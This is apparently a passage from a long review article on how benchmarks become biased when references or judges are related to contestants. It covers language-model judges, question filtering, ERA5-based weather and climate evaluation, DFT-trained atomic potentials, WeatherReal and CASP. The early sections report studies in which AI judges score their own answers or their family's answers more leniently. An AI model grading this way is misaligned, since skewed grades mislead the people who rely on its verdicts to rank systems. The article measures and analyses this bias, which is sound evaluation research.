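$S$ is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is how high the judge scores in general, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly its scores follow the human ones. Each bracketed term equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ is the judge's bonus for its own answers, and $\lambda_F$ is the bonus that judges of family $F$ give to answers from other models in the family. The remaining terms are a baseline, an adjustment for the quality being rated, and random error.

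The researchers illustrate this with a judge whose $\beta$ is 0.8 and whose $\gamma$ is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. Without the human scores, the same 0.25 bonus could look large or small, because it would partly hide the gap if the judge's answers were worse and exaggerate their lead if they were better.

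The researchers found self-preference in the GPT models and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but almost none in two older Claude models. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than their human scores warranted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The results were similar when the researchers controlled for answer length, and when they replaced the human scores with the average scores of judges from other families.

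These bonuses are small but can affect a ranking, because most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a 0.02 difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the leading models of their time, would be about as large as the measured self-preference. The order of two such models could depend on which one grades them.

Noise in the human scores $S$ may account for part of the measured bias, because it makes the regression correct for only part of the difference in quality and attribute the rest to $\gamma$. If half of the variation in $S$ were noise, and a perfectly fair judge's own answers were better than the others by 0.04, the regression would show a bonus of 0.02. This error would make strong models look self-preferring and weak ones self-critical, which is roughly the pattern for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B.

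The human scores were fairly noisy. The raters' average agreement was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low alpha partly reflects how many answers received high scores, since all three raters agreed 81 percent of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variation among raters can inflate the estimates of self-preference. But noise does not fully explain the result, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4o, also showed self-preference.

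*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects when model judges chose between two answers. Human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers checked whether judges chose answers from their own family more often than the annotators and unrelated judges did. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured its family by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points.

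In the other three combinations, judges did not consistently favour their own family. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of GPT-4, an older model from the same family, by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own answers by 3.2 points. The average effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), the most subjective criteria, and smallest for safety (1.7). Annotators called 95 percent of the safety comparisons a tie, so there were few real differences in safety for judges to detect.

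### A safety benchmark graded by its contestants

Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) used three of the models they tested in *CAREBench* as judges. The benchmark has 500 prompts about risks to children, and a response fails if it makes the risk worse. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each score every response from 1 to 5. The benchmark uses a weighted average of these scores, with 70 percent of the weight on Claude, 25 percent on GPT and 5 percent on Gemini. The researchers chose these weights because they matched human judgements best.

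Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rates, at 2.3 and 7.0 percent, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 58.0 percent. The large weight on Claude's scores might have produced this order.

To check for self-preference, the researchers fitted a regression to 7,489 individual verdicts. It estimated the effect of a judge and a response coming from the same family, controlling for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed. The coefficient was −0.350 and highly significant. The odds of a failing verdict were about 30 percent lower when the judge was related to the model it graded. If unrelated judges would fail 30 percent of a model's responses, a related judge would fail about 23 percent.

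The bias is too small to explain Claude's lead. In the same regression, which corrects for the family effect, the other models' coefficients relative to Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0.92 for Gemini to 1.83 for GPT-5.4. Removing Claude from the panel also left the overall ranking similar. The bias could matter more among the models in the middle, because the gaps between Gemini (0.92), Grok (0.95) and Kimi (1.03) were much smaller than the bias of 0.35. Of these three, only Gemini had a model from its own family on the panel, but that model's weight of 5 percent limited how much the bias could favor Gemini.

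This regression uses no human scores, so it measures only how judges differ from one another. If the Claude judge rates Claude's responses more leniently than the other judges do, the regression cannot show which of them is right. The panel's agreement with parents (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55) was about the same as the parents' agreement with one another, which supports the panel as a whole but does not rule out a small bias towards particular models.

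### Language models share preferences across families

Self-preference may also be hard to separate from a general preference for machine-written text. Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by a language model. The models chose the machine-written product description far more often than people did. The same five models had written the machine descriptions, so Żatuchin could check whether each also favoured its own.

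Żatuchin measures how often each judge chose each writer's text over the human one, then adjusts for writers whose text all judges tend to choose and for judges that tend to choose machine-written text in general. The remaining difference is how much more often a judge chose its own text. Across the three datasets this was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the data are consistent with no self-preference.

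The study could probably have detected an average effect of about 3.4 points or more, but not a smaller one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not favour each other's texts either, but one pair of related models is too little evidence to say much about families. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question matters to its business.

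The preference the judges shared was much larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95 percent of cases, while people chose them in 36 percent. A benchmark that uses a language model as judge could therefore favour machine-written answers over human ones even if no contestant is related to the judge.

Judges from different families also make many of the same mistakes. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges, all from different developers, agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.46) more than with the human annotators (0.28). When one of them disagreed with the annotators, another disagreed too in 69 percent of cases. On average, judges from the same family agreed with each other hardly more than judges from different families did (0.30 against 0.29). Only one annotator labeled each comparison, so some of these apparent errors may be human mistakes, but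 unrelated judges would be unlikely to share so many of their errors by chance.

One possible cause is that judges favor text that is easy for them to predict. Żatuchin cites a study by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave such text higher scores, whoever wrote it. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured predictability as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median perplexity was 1.32 on its own text, 2.60 on text from other models of similar size and 7.04 on human text. If judges do reward predictability, they would strongly favor machine-written text over human text, and less strongly favor their own text over that of other models.

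Schaffelder and Gatt also found that further training reduced self-preference. It fell most when the training texts came from people, less when they came from several language models, and least when they came from one model. Because training can change a judge's self-preference, a measurement for one version may not hold for the next.

### Keeping only the questions that certain models fail

Builders of hard tests often try out candidate questions on a group of models and discard the questions that most of the models answer correctly. This puts those models at a disadvantage, because the test then consists partly of questions they got wrong.

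Suppose models A, A2 and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. A2 is a close relative of A, and B is unrelated. The benchmark's builders use A as a filter and keep only the 40 questions it failed. A2 has most of the same weaknesses as A and answers 10 of the 40 correctly, while B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it answers 24 correctly.

| Model | All 100 questions | The 40 that A failed | The 60 that A solved |
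|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| A2, a relative | 60% | 25% | 83% |
| B, unrelated | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All three models are equally good, but the filter puts their scores 60 points apart. The last column shows the opposite rule, which favours the filter and its relative.

Real benchmarks use several models and a threshold, which makes the effect smaller. *MMLU-Pro*, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Under this rule, one model's answer affects the selection only when exactly four of the other seven are right. The question is then dropped if the model is also right and kept if it is wrong, so the model fails every one of these questions that stays in the test.

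*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) measures this penalty on *BigCodeBench*, a set of programming tasks. The *BigCodeBench-Hard* subset includes only tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve and that meet other criteria. The study simulates many such panels from the models' stored results. It compares a model's score on the selected tasks when an outside model replaces it on the panel with its score when the outside model replaces another member instead. For panels of eight, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.05 points.

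Most of this penalty came from scoring models on the same answers they had voted with. *BigCodeBench* gives each task in two forms, one asking the model to complete a partly written program and the other describing the task in plain language. When the models voted with their answers to the first form and were scored on the second, the penalty fell to 1.24 points. This suggests that much of the loss came from failures specific to one attempt or one wording. The remaining 1.24 points suggest that the selected tasks also expose some of the model's lasting weaknesses.

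The penalty also affected non-voting relatives of the panel members. The study compares a panel that had four of its eight members from one line of models with a panel that had only one member from that line. Non-voting models from that line scored lower on the first panel's tasks than on the second's, even after an adjustment for how comparable models from other lines did on the two sets. Leaving a contestant off the panel therefore doesn't fully protect it if its relatives are on the panel.

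*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) shows how strong filtering can make a ranking unreliable. The researchers used an algorithm called AFLite, which removes examples that are easy to classify using a model's internal representation of them. They applied it to MNLI and SNLI, two collections of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After filtering with the strongest models, nearly every contestant scored between 35 and 45 percent, where guessing would give about 33. The scores were so close that a few examples could change a model's rank. The researchers warn that the filtered test can be unfairly hard for contestants built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

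*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, shows why such effects are hard to find after a benchmark is finished. The paper used models from five families to build the test, then checked whether those families had an advantage by comparing 15 of their models with three unrelated general-purpose models, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. It argues that a filtering advantage should put all five families ahead of the unrelated models, and it attributes the differences it found to capability, particularly that of the strong Claude and GPT models.

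That explanation may be right, but the comparison is a weak test of it. Three unrelated models are a small control group, and a family's score combines its real safety with any effect of the filter. A family could therefore rank high even if the filter lowered its score, or low even if the filter raised it. Comparing these scores with scores on the candidate conversations before filtering would show whether the filter moved the five families up or down relative to the others.

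## When is a related reference the right choice?

Weather services have good reasons to score forecasts against analyses, even though they know the two share errors. An analysis has a value at every grid point, including the middle of the Pacific and the air 10 km up, where there are few direct measurements. A benchmark that used only weather stations would mostly test forecasts for North America and Europe, where stations are densest. An analysis is also physically consistent, because the forecast model that helps produce it ties the winds to the pressure and temperature. Checking whether a forecast storm has the right structure requires a complete field of this kind.

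Measurements have faults too, as Ben-Bouallègue (2026) points out in *What is a realistic forecast?* An analysis system compares every reading with its first guess, which limits the damage one broken thermometer can do. Evaluators who score forecasts directly against station readings have to find the broken thermometer themselves. Bröcker and colleagues want benchmarks to include real observations, but they concede that interpreting them takes expertise. That is a drawback, since benchmarks are useful partly because they let AI researchers with no background in meteorology contribute.

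Observations are not fully independent either, since most of the good ones have already gone into the analysis. In the earlier example, a thermometer with an error of 0.75 degrees helped to produce an analysis with an error of 0.6 degrees. The analysis typically differs from that thermometer by only 0.45 degrees, but it would differ by 0.96 degrees from an equally good thermometer that it did not use.

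This objection is weaker for forecasts than for analyses, because a forecast made today cannot contain the random error of a reading taken next week. Only a lasting fault, such as a thermometer that always reads too warm in sunshine, can pass through years of analyses into a learned model's training data.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Much of the disagreement about related references comes from confusing fidelity with accuracy. A system's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces its source, and its *accuracy* is how closely it matches reality. A related reference measures fidelity, which is sometimes what a user needs. For example, an engineer who wants a fast replacement for a slow simulation, and already knows how to correct the simulation's errors, wants the replacement to make the same errors.

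Fidelity also limits how inaccurate a system can be, provided we know the source's own error. Let $D$ be the RMSE of a system against its source, and $S$ the RMSE of the source against the truth. The system's true RMSE then satisfies

$$|D - S| \;\le\; \text{true RMSE} \;\le\; D + S.$$

If a learned model reproduces its source to within 0.5 degrees and the source is typically wrong by 0.6, the model's true error is between 0.1 and 1.1 degrees. If the model's departures from the source are uncorrelated with the source's errors, it is 0.78. Without a value for the source's error, the model's error has no known upper limit, so a model that matches its source to within 0.5 degrees could be 5 degrees from the truth.

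The relative sizes of $D$ and $S$ also determine what is worth improving. If $S$ is 2 degrees and $D$ is 0.1 degrees, the true error is between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees, so a developer would gain almost nothing by halving $D$ and would need a better source to reduce the error much.

### Climate models scored on ERA5 by design

*AIMIP Phase 1* compares eight AI models of the atmosphere from six groups. Its rules require the AI part of every model to be trained only on ERA5, which the organisers also chose as the reference to match. Each model simulates the period from late 1978 to 2024 five times, given the historical sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The simulations are not meant to predict the weather on particular days, so the comparison uses long-term statistics such as average temperature, warming trends and the response to El Niño. The organisers acknowledge that observations constrain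 some of ERA5's contents poorly, including rainfall and certain climate trends.

This design suits comparisons among the AI models. They all had the same source, so differences between them mostly reflect how their developers built them. NeuralGCM, ArchesWeather and DLESyM, for example, followed ERA5's faster warming after 2014 better than ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 did. (DLESyM's result is less clean, because its training data ran until June 2016 and so included 18 months of the test period.)

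The design gives much weaker support for the claim that AI models simulate the climate better than physics-based ones. Most of the AI models had smaller biases than CM4, a physics-based model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the paper notes that CM4 was not tuned directly against ERA5. CM4's run also ends in 2014, so the comparison covers only years on which the AI models trained, and their biases were typically larger afterwards. CM4 does not fully reproduce ERA5's rainfall trend over the central Pacific. The paper says this may not be a fault, since ERA5's rainfall trends differ from those in observational datasets, which would be a more appropriate reference for models like CM4.

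Matching the past is also limited evidence that a model can simulate a different climate. The organisers asked for extra runs with the sea surface 2 and 4 degrees warmer everywhere. No reanalysis of such a world exists, but physics-based models predict that land would warm more than the ocean. NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to this pattern. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 implausibly predicted that land would cool. These are the same three models that lagged behind ERA5's recent warming, so comparing them with the related reference had given a useful warning. But ArchesWeather, which had followed the recent warming well, did not predict the extra warming over land.

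### Atomic forces scored against an approximation

Chemistry has a similar problem, but researchers can measure the source's error separately. Simulating a molecule or crystal requires its energy and the forces on its atoms. Exact quantum-mechanical calculations take too much computation for most systems, so chemists usually rely on density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how electrons interact. The approximation has many versions, called functionals, and PBE is one of the most common. Machine-learned potentials are models trained on DFT results to predict energies and forces with a tiny fraction of the computation. Most benchmarks score them against more DFT results. Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) call this "training-evaluation circularity" in *UniFFBench*.

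*Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with experiments instead. The table gives RMSEs for up to 222 molecules and 44 solids. Atomization energy is the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into single atoms, and cohesive energy is the same quantity for a solid. The lattice constant is the size of a crystal's repeating unit, and the bulk modulus is the crystal's resistance to compression.

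| Prediction from | Atomization energy (eV/atom) | Cohesive energy (eV/atom) | Lattice constant (Å) | Bulk modulus (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBE calculation | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 16.5 |
| Model trained on PBE | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 18.4 |
| Model trained on r²SCAN, a newer functional | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 11.5 |

For lattice constants, the model trained on PBE is as inaccurate as PBE itself. Matching PBE more closely would probably not reduce the error, but training on the newer functional cut it by more than half. A benchmark that scored models against PBE would have hidden this gain or counted it as a loss.

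The energies look quite different. The model trained on PBE has twice the error of a PBE calculation, so much of its error comes from failing to reproduce its source. By the inequality above, it must differ from PBE by between 0.19 and 0.55 eV per atom on atomization energies. A better functional did not improve the energies either. Kellner and colleagues attribute the misfit to training data that consist mostly of slightly distorted solids, whereas these energies also depend on isolated atoms. Scoring against PBE would have been useful here, because it would have exposed the problem without any experiments. (The PBE row comes from an earlier paper, and Kellner and colleagues removed some outliers, so the rows may not cover exactly the same substances.)

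Mannan and colleagues tested models on about 1,500 minerals. Two models with very large training sets, UMA and MACE-OMAT, had average density errors of 5.3 and 6.9 percent, above the 2 to 3 percent that the team considers acceptable in practice. The team plausibly attributes these errors to biases in the training data, but the figures combine the error in the DFT training data with the models' misfit to that data. Separating the two would require DFT calculations for the same minerals.

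Comparing one DFT database with another answers a narrower question. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) scored fourteen models on 1.45 million metallic structures from AFLOW, a database that none of the models had trained on. They first measured how far AFLOW was from other databases. AFLOW and the Alexandria database differ by an average of 16.4 meV per atom on the structures they share, excluding the few with enormous disagreements. The best model differed from AFLOW by 15.1 meV per atom on the same structures. Hart and Pursley conclude that AFLOW can no longer show whether the model or Alexandria is closer to the correct PBE answer.

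AFLOW's computing settings are independent of those used for the models' training data, but both use PBE, so any error in PBE affects the models and the reference alike. Finding that error takes an experiment or a better method. *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026) uses quantum Monte Carlo, a more exact calculation, for this purpose. It warns that potentials trained on DFT data may inherit systematic biases and may not transfer reliably between classes of materials.

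Even a fidelity score can be misleading if the source data are noisy. In *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) recalculated the forces for 1,000 structures from each of four training datasets, using the same functional but stricter numerical settings. The typical change was smallest for the SPICE dataset, at 1.7 meV/Å, and largest for part of ANI-1x, at 33.2 meV/Å, while general-purpose models can have errors as low as 10 meV/Å. A model that had learned the functional perfectly would therefore appear to be wrong by about 33 meV/Å on that part of ANI-1x.

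### When a model improves on its source

The lower limit in the inequality is $|D - S|$, not $S$, so a model can be more accurate than its source. Koehler and Thuerey (2025) found cases of this in *Neural Emulator Superiority*. They trained neural networks only on the output of deliberately crude equation solvers, then compared both with a much better solver. One test used the Burgers equation, a simple model of how a shock wave forms. The crude solver cut its calculation short at every step, so it moved the shocks incorrectly. A network trained only on the early, smooth part of the simulations moved them more accurately than the crude solver did, at least for a while.

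Koehler and Thuerey's explanation is that a network's structure makes some patterns easier to learn than others, and a solver's errors may be among the harder ones. *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) describes a similar effect with low-precision DFT data, which contain artificial energy jumps. The models could not reproduce these jumps, so they partly recovered the smoother high-precision results. Koehler and Thuerey stress that such gains occur only under certain conditions. When they do, a reference from the same source penalises the better model.

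Developers can make a larger gain by using theoretical knowledge of the source's errors. In *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*, Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained one model of the ammonia molecule on several quantum-chemistry methods at two levels of numerical detail. They then used a standard formula to extrapolate its predictions to unlimited detail. The mean absolute error against a more accurate calculation was 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the best method in the training data.

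The inequality also holds for mean absolute errors, so these predictions must differ from that best method by at least 0.068 kcal/mol on average. A benchmark that used the method as its reference would rank them behind a model that copied it to within 0.02 kcal/mol, although the copy would be roughly four times as far from the better calculation as these predictions are. A measurement on ammonia supports the improvement. The molecule can flip inside out by quantum tunnelling, which splits its lowest energy level by a measured 0.793 cm⁻¹. The extrapolated predictions gave 0.754, and the same model's imitation of the best training method gave 0.669. Dral and colleagues have shown this only for individual molecules and say it is an open question whether general-purpose models can do the same.

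### What a learned weather model should inherit

Wahl (2026), of the German weather service, bases a test on these possibilities in *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models*. Developers tune physics-based models to reduce their differences from observations, whereas learned models are trained to reproduce a reanalysis. A learned model should therefore have about the same errors against observations as the reanalysis does. If its errors are larger, it may have learned the reanalysis badly. If they are smaller, Wahl asks whether the model has gained information from beyond the reanalysis, and from where. It may also not have learned some of the reanalysis's errors, as happened with the networks trained on crude solvers.

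The comparison in northern Norway partly fits this expectation. FourCastNet 3 underestimated the winds by almost the same amount as ERA5, but GraphCast underestimated them more, so it had added its own error.

Error sizes alone do not reveal whether two datasets contain the same information. Wahl therefore uses a method from Glowienka-Hense and colleagues that separates shared from added information with partial correlations. Let $o$ be the station readings, $a$ the reanalysis and $m$ the learned forecasts, and let $r_{oa}$ be the correlation between readings and reanalysis. The partial correlation $r_{om\cdot a}$ is the correlation between readings and forecasts after subtracting from each whatever a straight-line fit to the reanalysis can predict. The share of the variation in the readings that reanalysis and forecasts explain together is

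$$R^2 = r_{oa}^2 + (1 - r_{oa}^2)\, r_{om\cdot a}^2.$$

The last term is what the forecasts add. Exchanging $a$ and $m$ gives what the reanalysis adds, and the rest of $R^2$ is shared.

Suppose the reanalysis correlates at 0.9 with the readings, and two forecasts each correlate at 0.8 with the readings. The forecasts differ only in how closely they follow the reanalysis.

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
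|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the readings | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with the reanalysis | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Variation explained by both forecast and reanalysis | 63.6% | 58.3% |
| Variation explained only by the forecast | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Variation explained only by the reanalysis | 17.4% | 22.7% |

Forecast 1 would score better against the reanalysis, and the two forecasts would tie on correlation with the stations. But forecast 1 adds almost nothing to what is already in the reanalysis, while forecast 2 contributes new information. Ben-Bouallègue argues that new information can matter more than quality. Someone who already has one forecast gains more from a second that adds information than from a better one that adds none.

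Constant offsets don't affect correlations, so this method would miss the weak winds in Norway, and evaluators need to check average errors separately. It also needs station readings, so it cannot be used where there are none.

### Conditions for each choice

A related reference is easiest to justify when the goal is to replace the source, or when all the contestants learned from the same source and the question is which design learned it best. It is harder to justify when the contestants' ties to the source differ, as with a learned and a physics-based weather model. The ranking is then safe if the gap between the scores is large enough. By the inequality above, contestant A is certainly less accurate than B if A's RMSE against the reference exceeds B's by more than $2S$, twice the source's error. If the source's error is 0.6 degrees, the gap must exceed 1.2 degrees, which is more than most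 benchmarks find between good systems.

The rule is strict because it allows for the worst possible overlap of errors, and a smaller gap is often enough. For 500 hPa height five days ahead, switching between ERA5 and the IFS analysis hardly changed the IFS ensemble's score, so either analysis is probably good enough. For 2-metre temperature one day ahead, the same switch changed the score by more than a third. Claims about accuracy near the ground therefore need to be checked against measurements, even though stations are noisy and unevenly spread. Claims about rainfall also need this check, as does any claim that a model has become better than the data it learned from.

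## How is an independent reference built?

A benchmark built from thermometer readings can share errors with a weather model, even though the thermometers themselves do not. The benchmark's builders decide which readings to keep and which places to include, and the same readings may already have been used to train a contestant or set its starting state. Dependence can enter at six points, and there is a test for each.

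| Where dependence enters | How it happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Producer of the reference | A contestant or its relative computed the reference values | Score everyone against a second reference of different origin, and see whether the relative loses more than the others |
| Training targets | A contestant learned to predict the reference | Train the same model on a different target, or check whether each model scores best against its own target |
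| Model inputs | A contestant's starting data contain the reference or later observations | Start the contestant from other data |
| Assimilation | The reference readings also went into the analysis that a contestant starts from or learned from | Leave some readings out of the analysis, and compare scores at used and unused ones |
| Quality control | Builders discard readings that disagree with a model | Restore the discarded readings, or check them against neighbouring stations |
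| Choice of cases | A model's output decided which places, dates or questions are in the test | Score a random sample of the unfiltered candidates |

A ranking that changes under one of these tests reveals a problem, but an unchanged ranking is weaker evidence that there is none, because the replacement may have the same fault.

Gupta and colleagues in effect ran the second test in India, where most models came closest to the data they had trained on. Dependence introduced by quality control is easier to overlook. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that GEM-2, a learned model, had the lowest CRPS at weather stations for every variable and lead time. The paper describes the station check as independent of the reanalysis, but one of its filters removes readings that are outliers relative to ERA5.

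### WeatherReal, step by step

*WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft benchmark that scores forecasts against readings taken near the ground. Its main version uses the Integrated Surface Database (ISD), a public US collection that combines more than 100 sources, including airport reports. A second version uses Synoptic, a commercial service that also includes readings from volunteers' home stations. In 2023, 12,901 stations reported temperature in the ISD version and 53,325 in the Synoptic version.

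Jin and colleagues reduced each ISD record to one value per hour. They then looked for duplicates, because the database lists some stations under several identifiers, and a station listed three times would count three times in the score. They merged two records if their locations, heights and names were similar and at least 70 percent of their simultaneous values agreed.

Quality control then removed about 1 percent of the data. Two of the checks use ERA5, but others need no model. One rejects temperatures beyond the world record, another flags sensors that report the same value for more than 48 hours, which have probably failed, and a third compares each station with its neighbours within 300 km.

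The first applies to temperature, dew point and pressure. For each station, the program takes a year of differences between the readings and ERA5 and fits a bell curve to them. The curve is centred on the median difference, and its width is 1.48 times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. The program starts looking for a gap in the differences where the curve's density falls below 0.01. If it finds a wide enough gap, it discards everything beyond it. For a median absolute deviation of 1 degree, the search starts 3.8 degrees from the median difference.

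The second check handles stations whose readings fall into separate groups, for instance because a sensor broke during the year. The program treats the group closest to ERA5 as the valid one, even if it is smaller. At one station, that group contained only 15 percent of the sea-level pressure readings.

WeatherReal is therefore not fully independent of ERA5. A constant offset between a station and ERA5 does no harm, because the curve is centred on the median difference. But the filter may remove genuine extremes that ERA5 missed. When Typhoon Talim hit Zhanjiang in southern China in July 2023, the station's pressure fell to about 975 hPa, and the check rejected the reading because ERA5 was 10 hPa off. Jin and colleagues added a rule that restores such lows if the pressure falls steadily beforehand and rises steadily afterwards. The filter does keep some readings that differ greatly from ERA5,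 such as 44.0 °C on the Greek island of Skyros on a day when ERA5's maximum there was 31.6 °C.

The effect on the scores is probably small. If the filter wrongly discarded one genuine reading in every thousand, and a model's forecasts missed those readings by 10 degrees, restoring them would add about 0.1 to the model's mean square error. Aurora's RMSE on WeatherReal, which is 2.42 degrees, would then rise by less than 1 percent. A change of that size could matter for a lead of 2 percent but hardly for one of 13 percent.

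The Synoptic version is a partial test, because Jin and colleagues did not apply their ERA5 checks to it. Aurora still outperformed the IFS on that version, except on sea-level pressure, where the two were level for about four days. The wind, cloud and rain data were not checked against ERA5 in either version, so they are less influenced by it, but they are also less reliable because they had only basic quality control.

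To compare a gridded forecast with a station, evaluators usually average the four surrounding grid points, giving more weight to the nearer ones. In their evaluation of WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues found that using only the nearest point gave worse scores, especially for coarser forecasts. Averaging does not correct for height, which matters most for surface pressure. Jin and colleagues report that a height correction would reduce the difference between ERA5 and station surface pressure about tenfold.

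WeatherReal proposes four tasks. The medium-range task covers seven days in steps of six hours, the short-range task covers three days hour by hour, and the nowcasting task covers 24 hours with a new forecast every hour. The last task covers weekly averages up to six weeks ahead. The main score is the RMSE, except for rain, which uses a score based on correctly forecast events. Jin and colleagues published provisional results for the medium-range task:

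| Forecast | Temperature RMSE (K) | Wind speed RMSE (m/s) | Sea-level pressure RMSE (hPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Point | 2.26 | 1.75 | – |
| Aurora | 2.42 | 2.19 | 2.94 |
| IFS | 2.77 | 2.25 | 3.10 |
| GFS | 3.17 | 2.46 | 3.48 |

Microsoft built the benchmark and both of the leading systems. MS-Point, which supplies the company's public forecasts, uses station readings to correct physics-based forecasts. If it learned from the same stations used to score it, part of its lead comes from fitting each station's quirks. That helps people near those stations, but it doesn't show how good the forecasts are elsewhere. MS-Point was also at a disadvantage because it started from an IFS run 12 hours older.

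Aurora started from a better analysis than the IFS did, because the analysis for the IFS's own forecasts must be ready sooner and uses fewer observations. Test data may also have leaked into Aurora's training, because at least one version was trained on data from 2023, the test year.

The station data revealed an error that a comparison with ERA5 would have missed. During the July 2023 heatwave in southeastern Europe, Aurora's lead over the IFS nearly disappeared for afternoon temperatures up to two days ahead. On the day of the Skyros reading, both forecasts were wrong in much the same places as ERA5.

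An independent reference can't make up for an unsuitable score. Ramavajjala and Mitra found that their version of FourCastNet had a much lower RMSE for rainfall at stations than the IFS, and even than ERA5, the data it was trained on. A forecast of no rain anywhere had an even lower RMSE. Most places are dry most of the time, so RMSE rewards forecasting too little rain.

### Withheld observations

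Builders can also leave some measurements out of the models' training data, but those measurements may still have helped to make the analysis that a model's forecasts start from. Wessel and colleagues checked their results on record heat against 5,778 stations. Neither of the learned models tested there, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, had trained directly on the station readings, but ERA5 and the IFS analysis had both assimilated them. That overlap matters little in a test of forecasts, though it would be a serious flaw in a test of analyses. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for records were 10 percent better than the IFS's, and WeatherGen's were 7 percent better.

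The most common design is to withhold individual stations at random, as Google did for WeatherNext 3. *Observation Assimilation Transformer* (2026) describes a network that estimates current weather from scattered station readings. The paper randomly splits 3,554 European stations into 2,134 for training, 710 for tuning and 710 for testing. Here too, a test station can have close neighbours in the training set.

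Withholding a whole region removes those neighbours. In a second experiment, the developers excluded every Swiss station from training, then gave the network current readings from 372 Swiss stations and had it estimate the readings at the other 94. This shows whether the network works in mountains it has not trained on, but only where closely spaced stations supply its inputs. To represent a region with few stations, the developers would also have to withhold most of the 372.

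Excluding a region from training does not reveal errors common to one type of station. *Vernier* (2026) describes a model that learns fine-scale surface weather from American station readings. Airports measure wind on 10-metre masts in open ground, whereas many volunteers' home stations are in sheltered places and record weaker winds. The developers retrained the model several times, leaving different station networks out of its wind training, and tested every version at 2,513 stations that none had trained on.

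When they left out the home stations, the model's winds at such stations became 0.70 to 1.50 m/s too fast. The average wind error at airports stayed between 1.12 and 1.14 m/s, and temperature and dew point changed by at most 0.02 degrees. The full model had evidently learned how sheltered a typical home station is. With a random split of stations, that knowledge improves the model's score because the test set also contains home stations. Whether it should count as skill depends on whether the user wants the wind in a back garden or the standard wind over open ground.

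### Predictions made before the answer exists

A test on past weather lets developers adjust their models or choose what to report after seeing the results. Bröcker and colleagues warn that forecast providers may select the measures, variables and periods that make their systems look best. In a blind prospective test, the organizers fix the rules first and collect the predictions before anyone can compare them with the answers.

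CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has worked this way since 1994. Every two years, contestants predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Laboratories tell the organisers which structures they are about to solve, and the organisers release only the molecules' sequences of building blocks, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains. Independent assessors later compare the submitted models with the experimental structures. Under the rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), assessors may not compete in the parts they judge.

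The 17th round accepted predictions from spring to the end of August 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for China's Xinhua news agency, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results.

Some researchers had claimed that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA, but in the 2024 round of these tests the new methods were usually no better than classical ones. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that 110 research groups took part and that 56 experimental groups supplied the 101 targets.

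For single proteins, the accuracy of the experiments now limits the test. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a model's backbone matches the experimental structure. The median of the best scores has been above 90 since 2020, and it hardly rose in 2024, despite a new version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction program. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions already agree with experiment as well as experimental uncertainty allows. Beyond that point, a slightly higher score no longer shows that a model is better.

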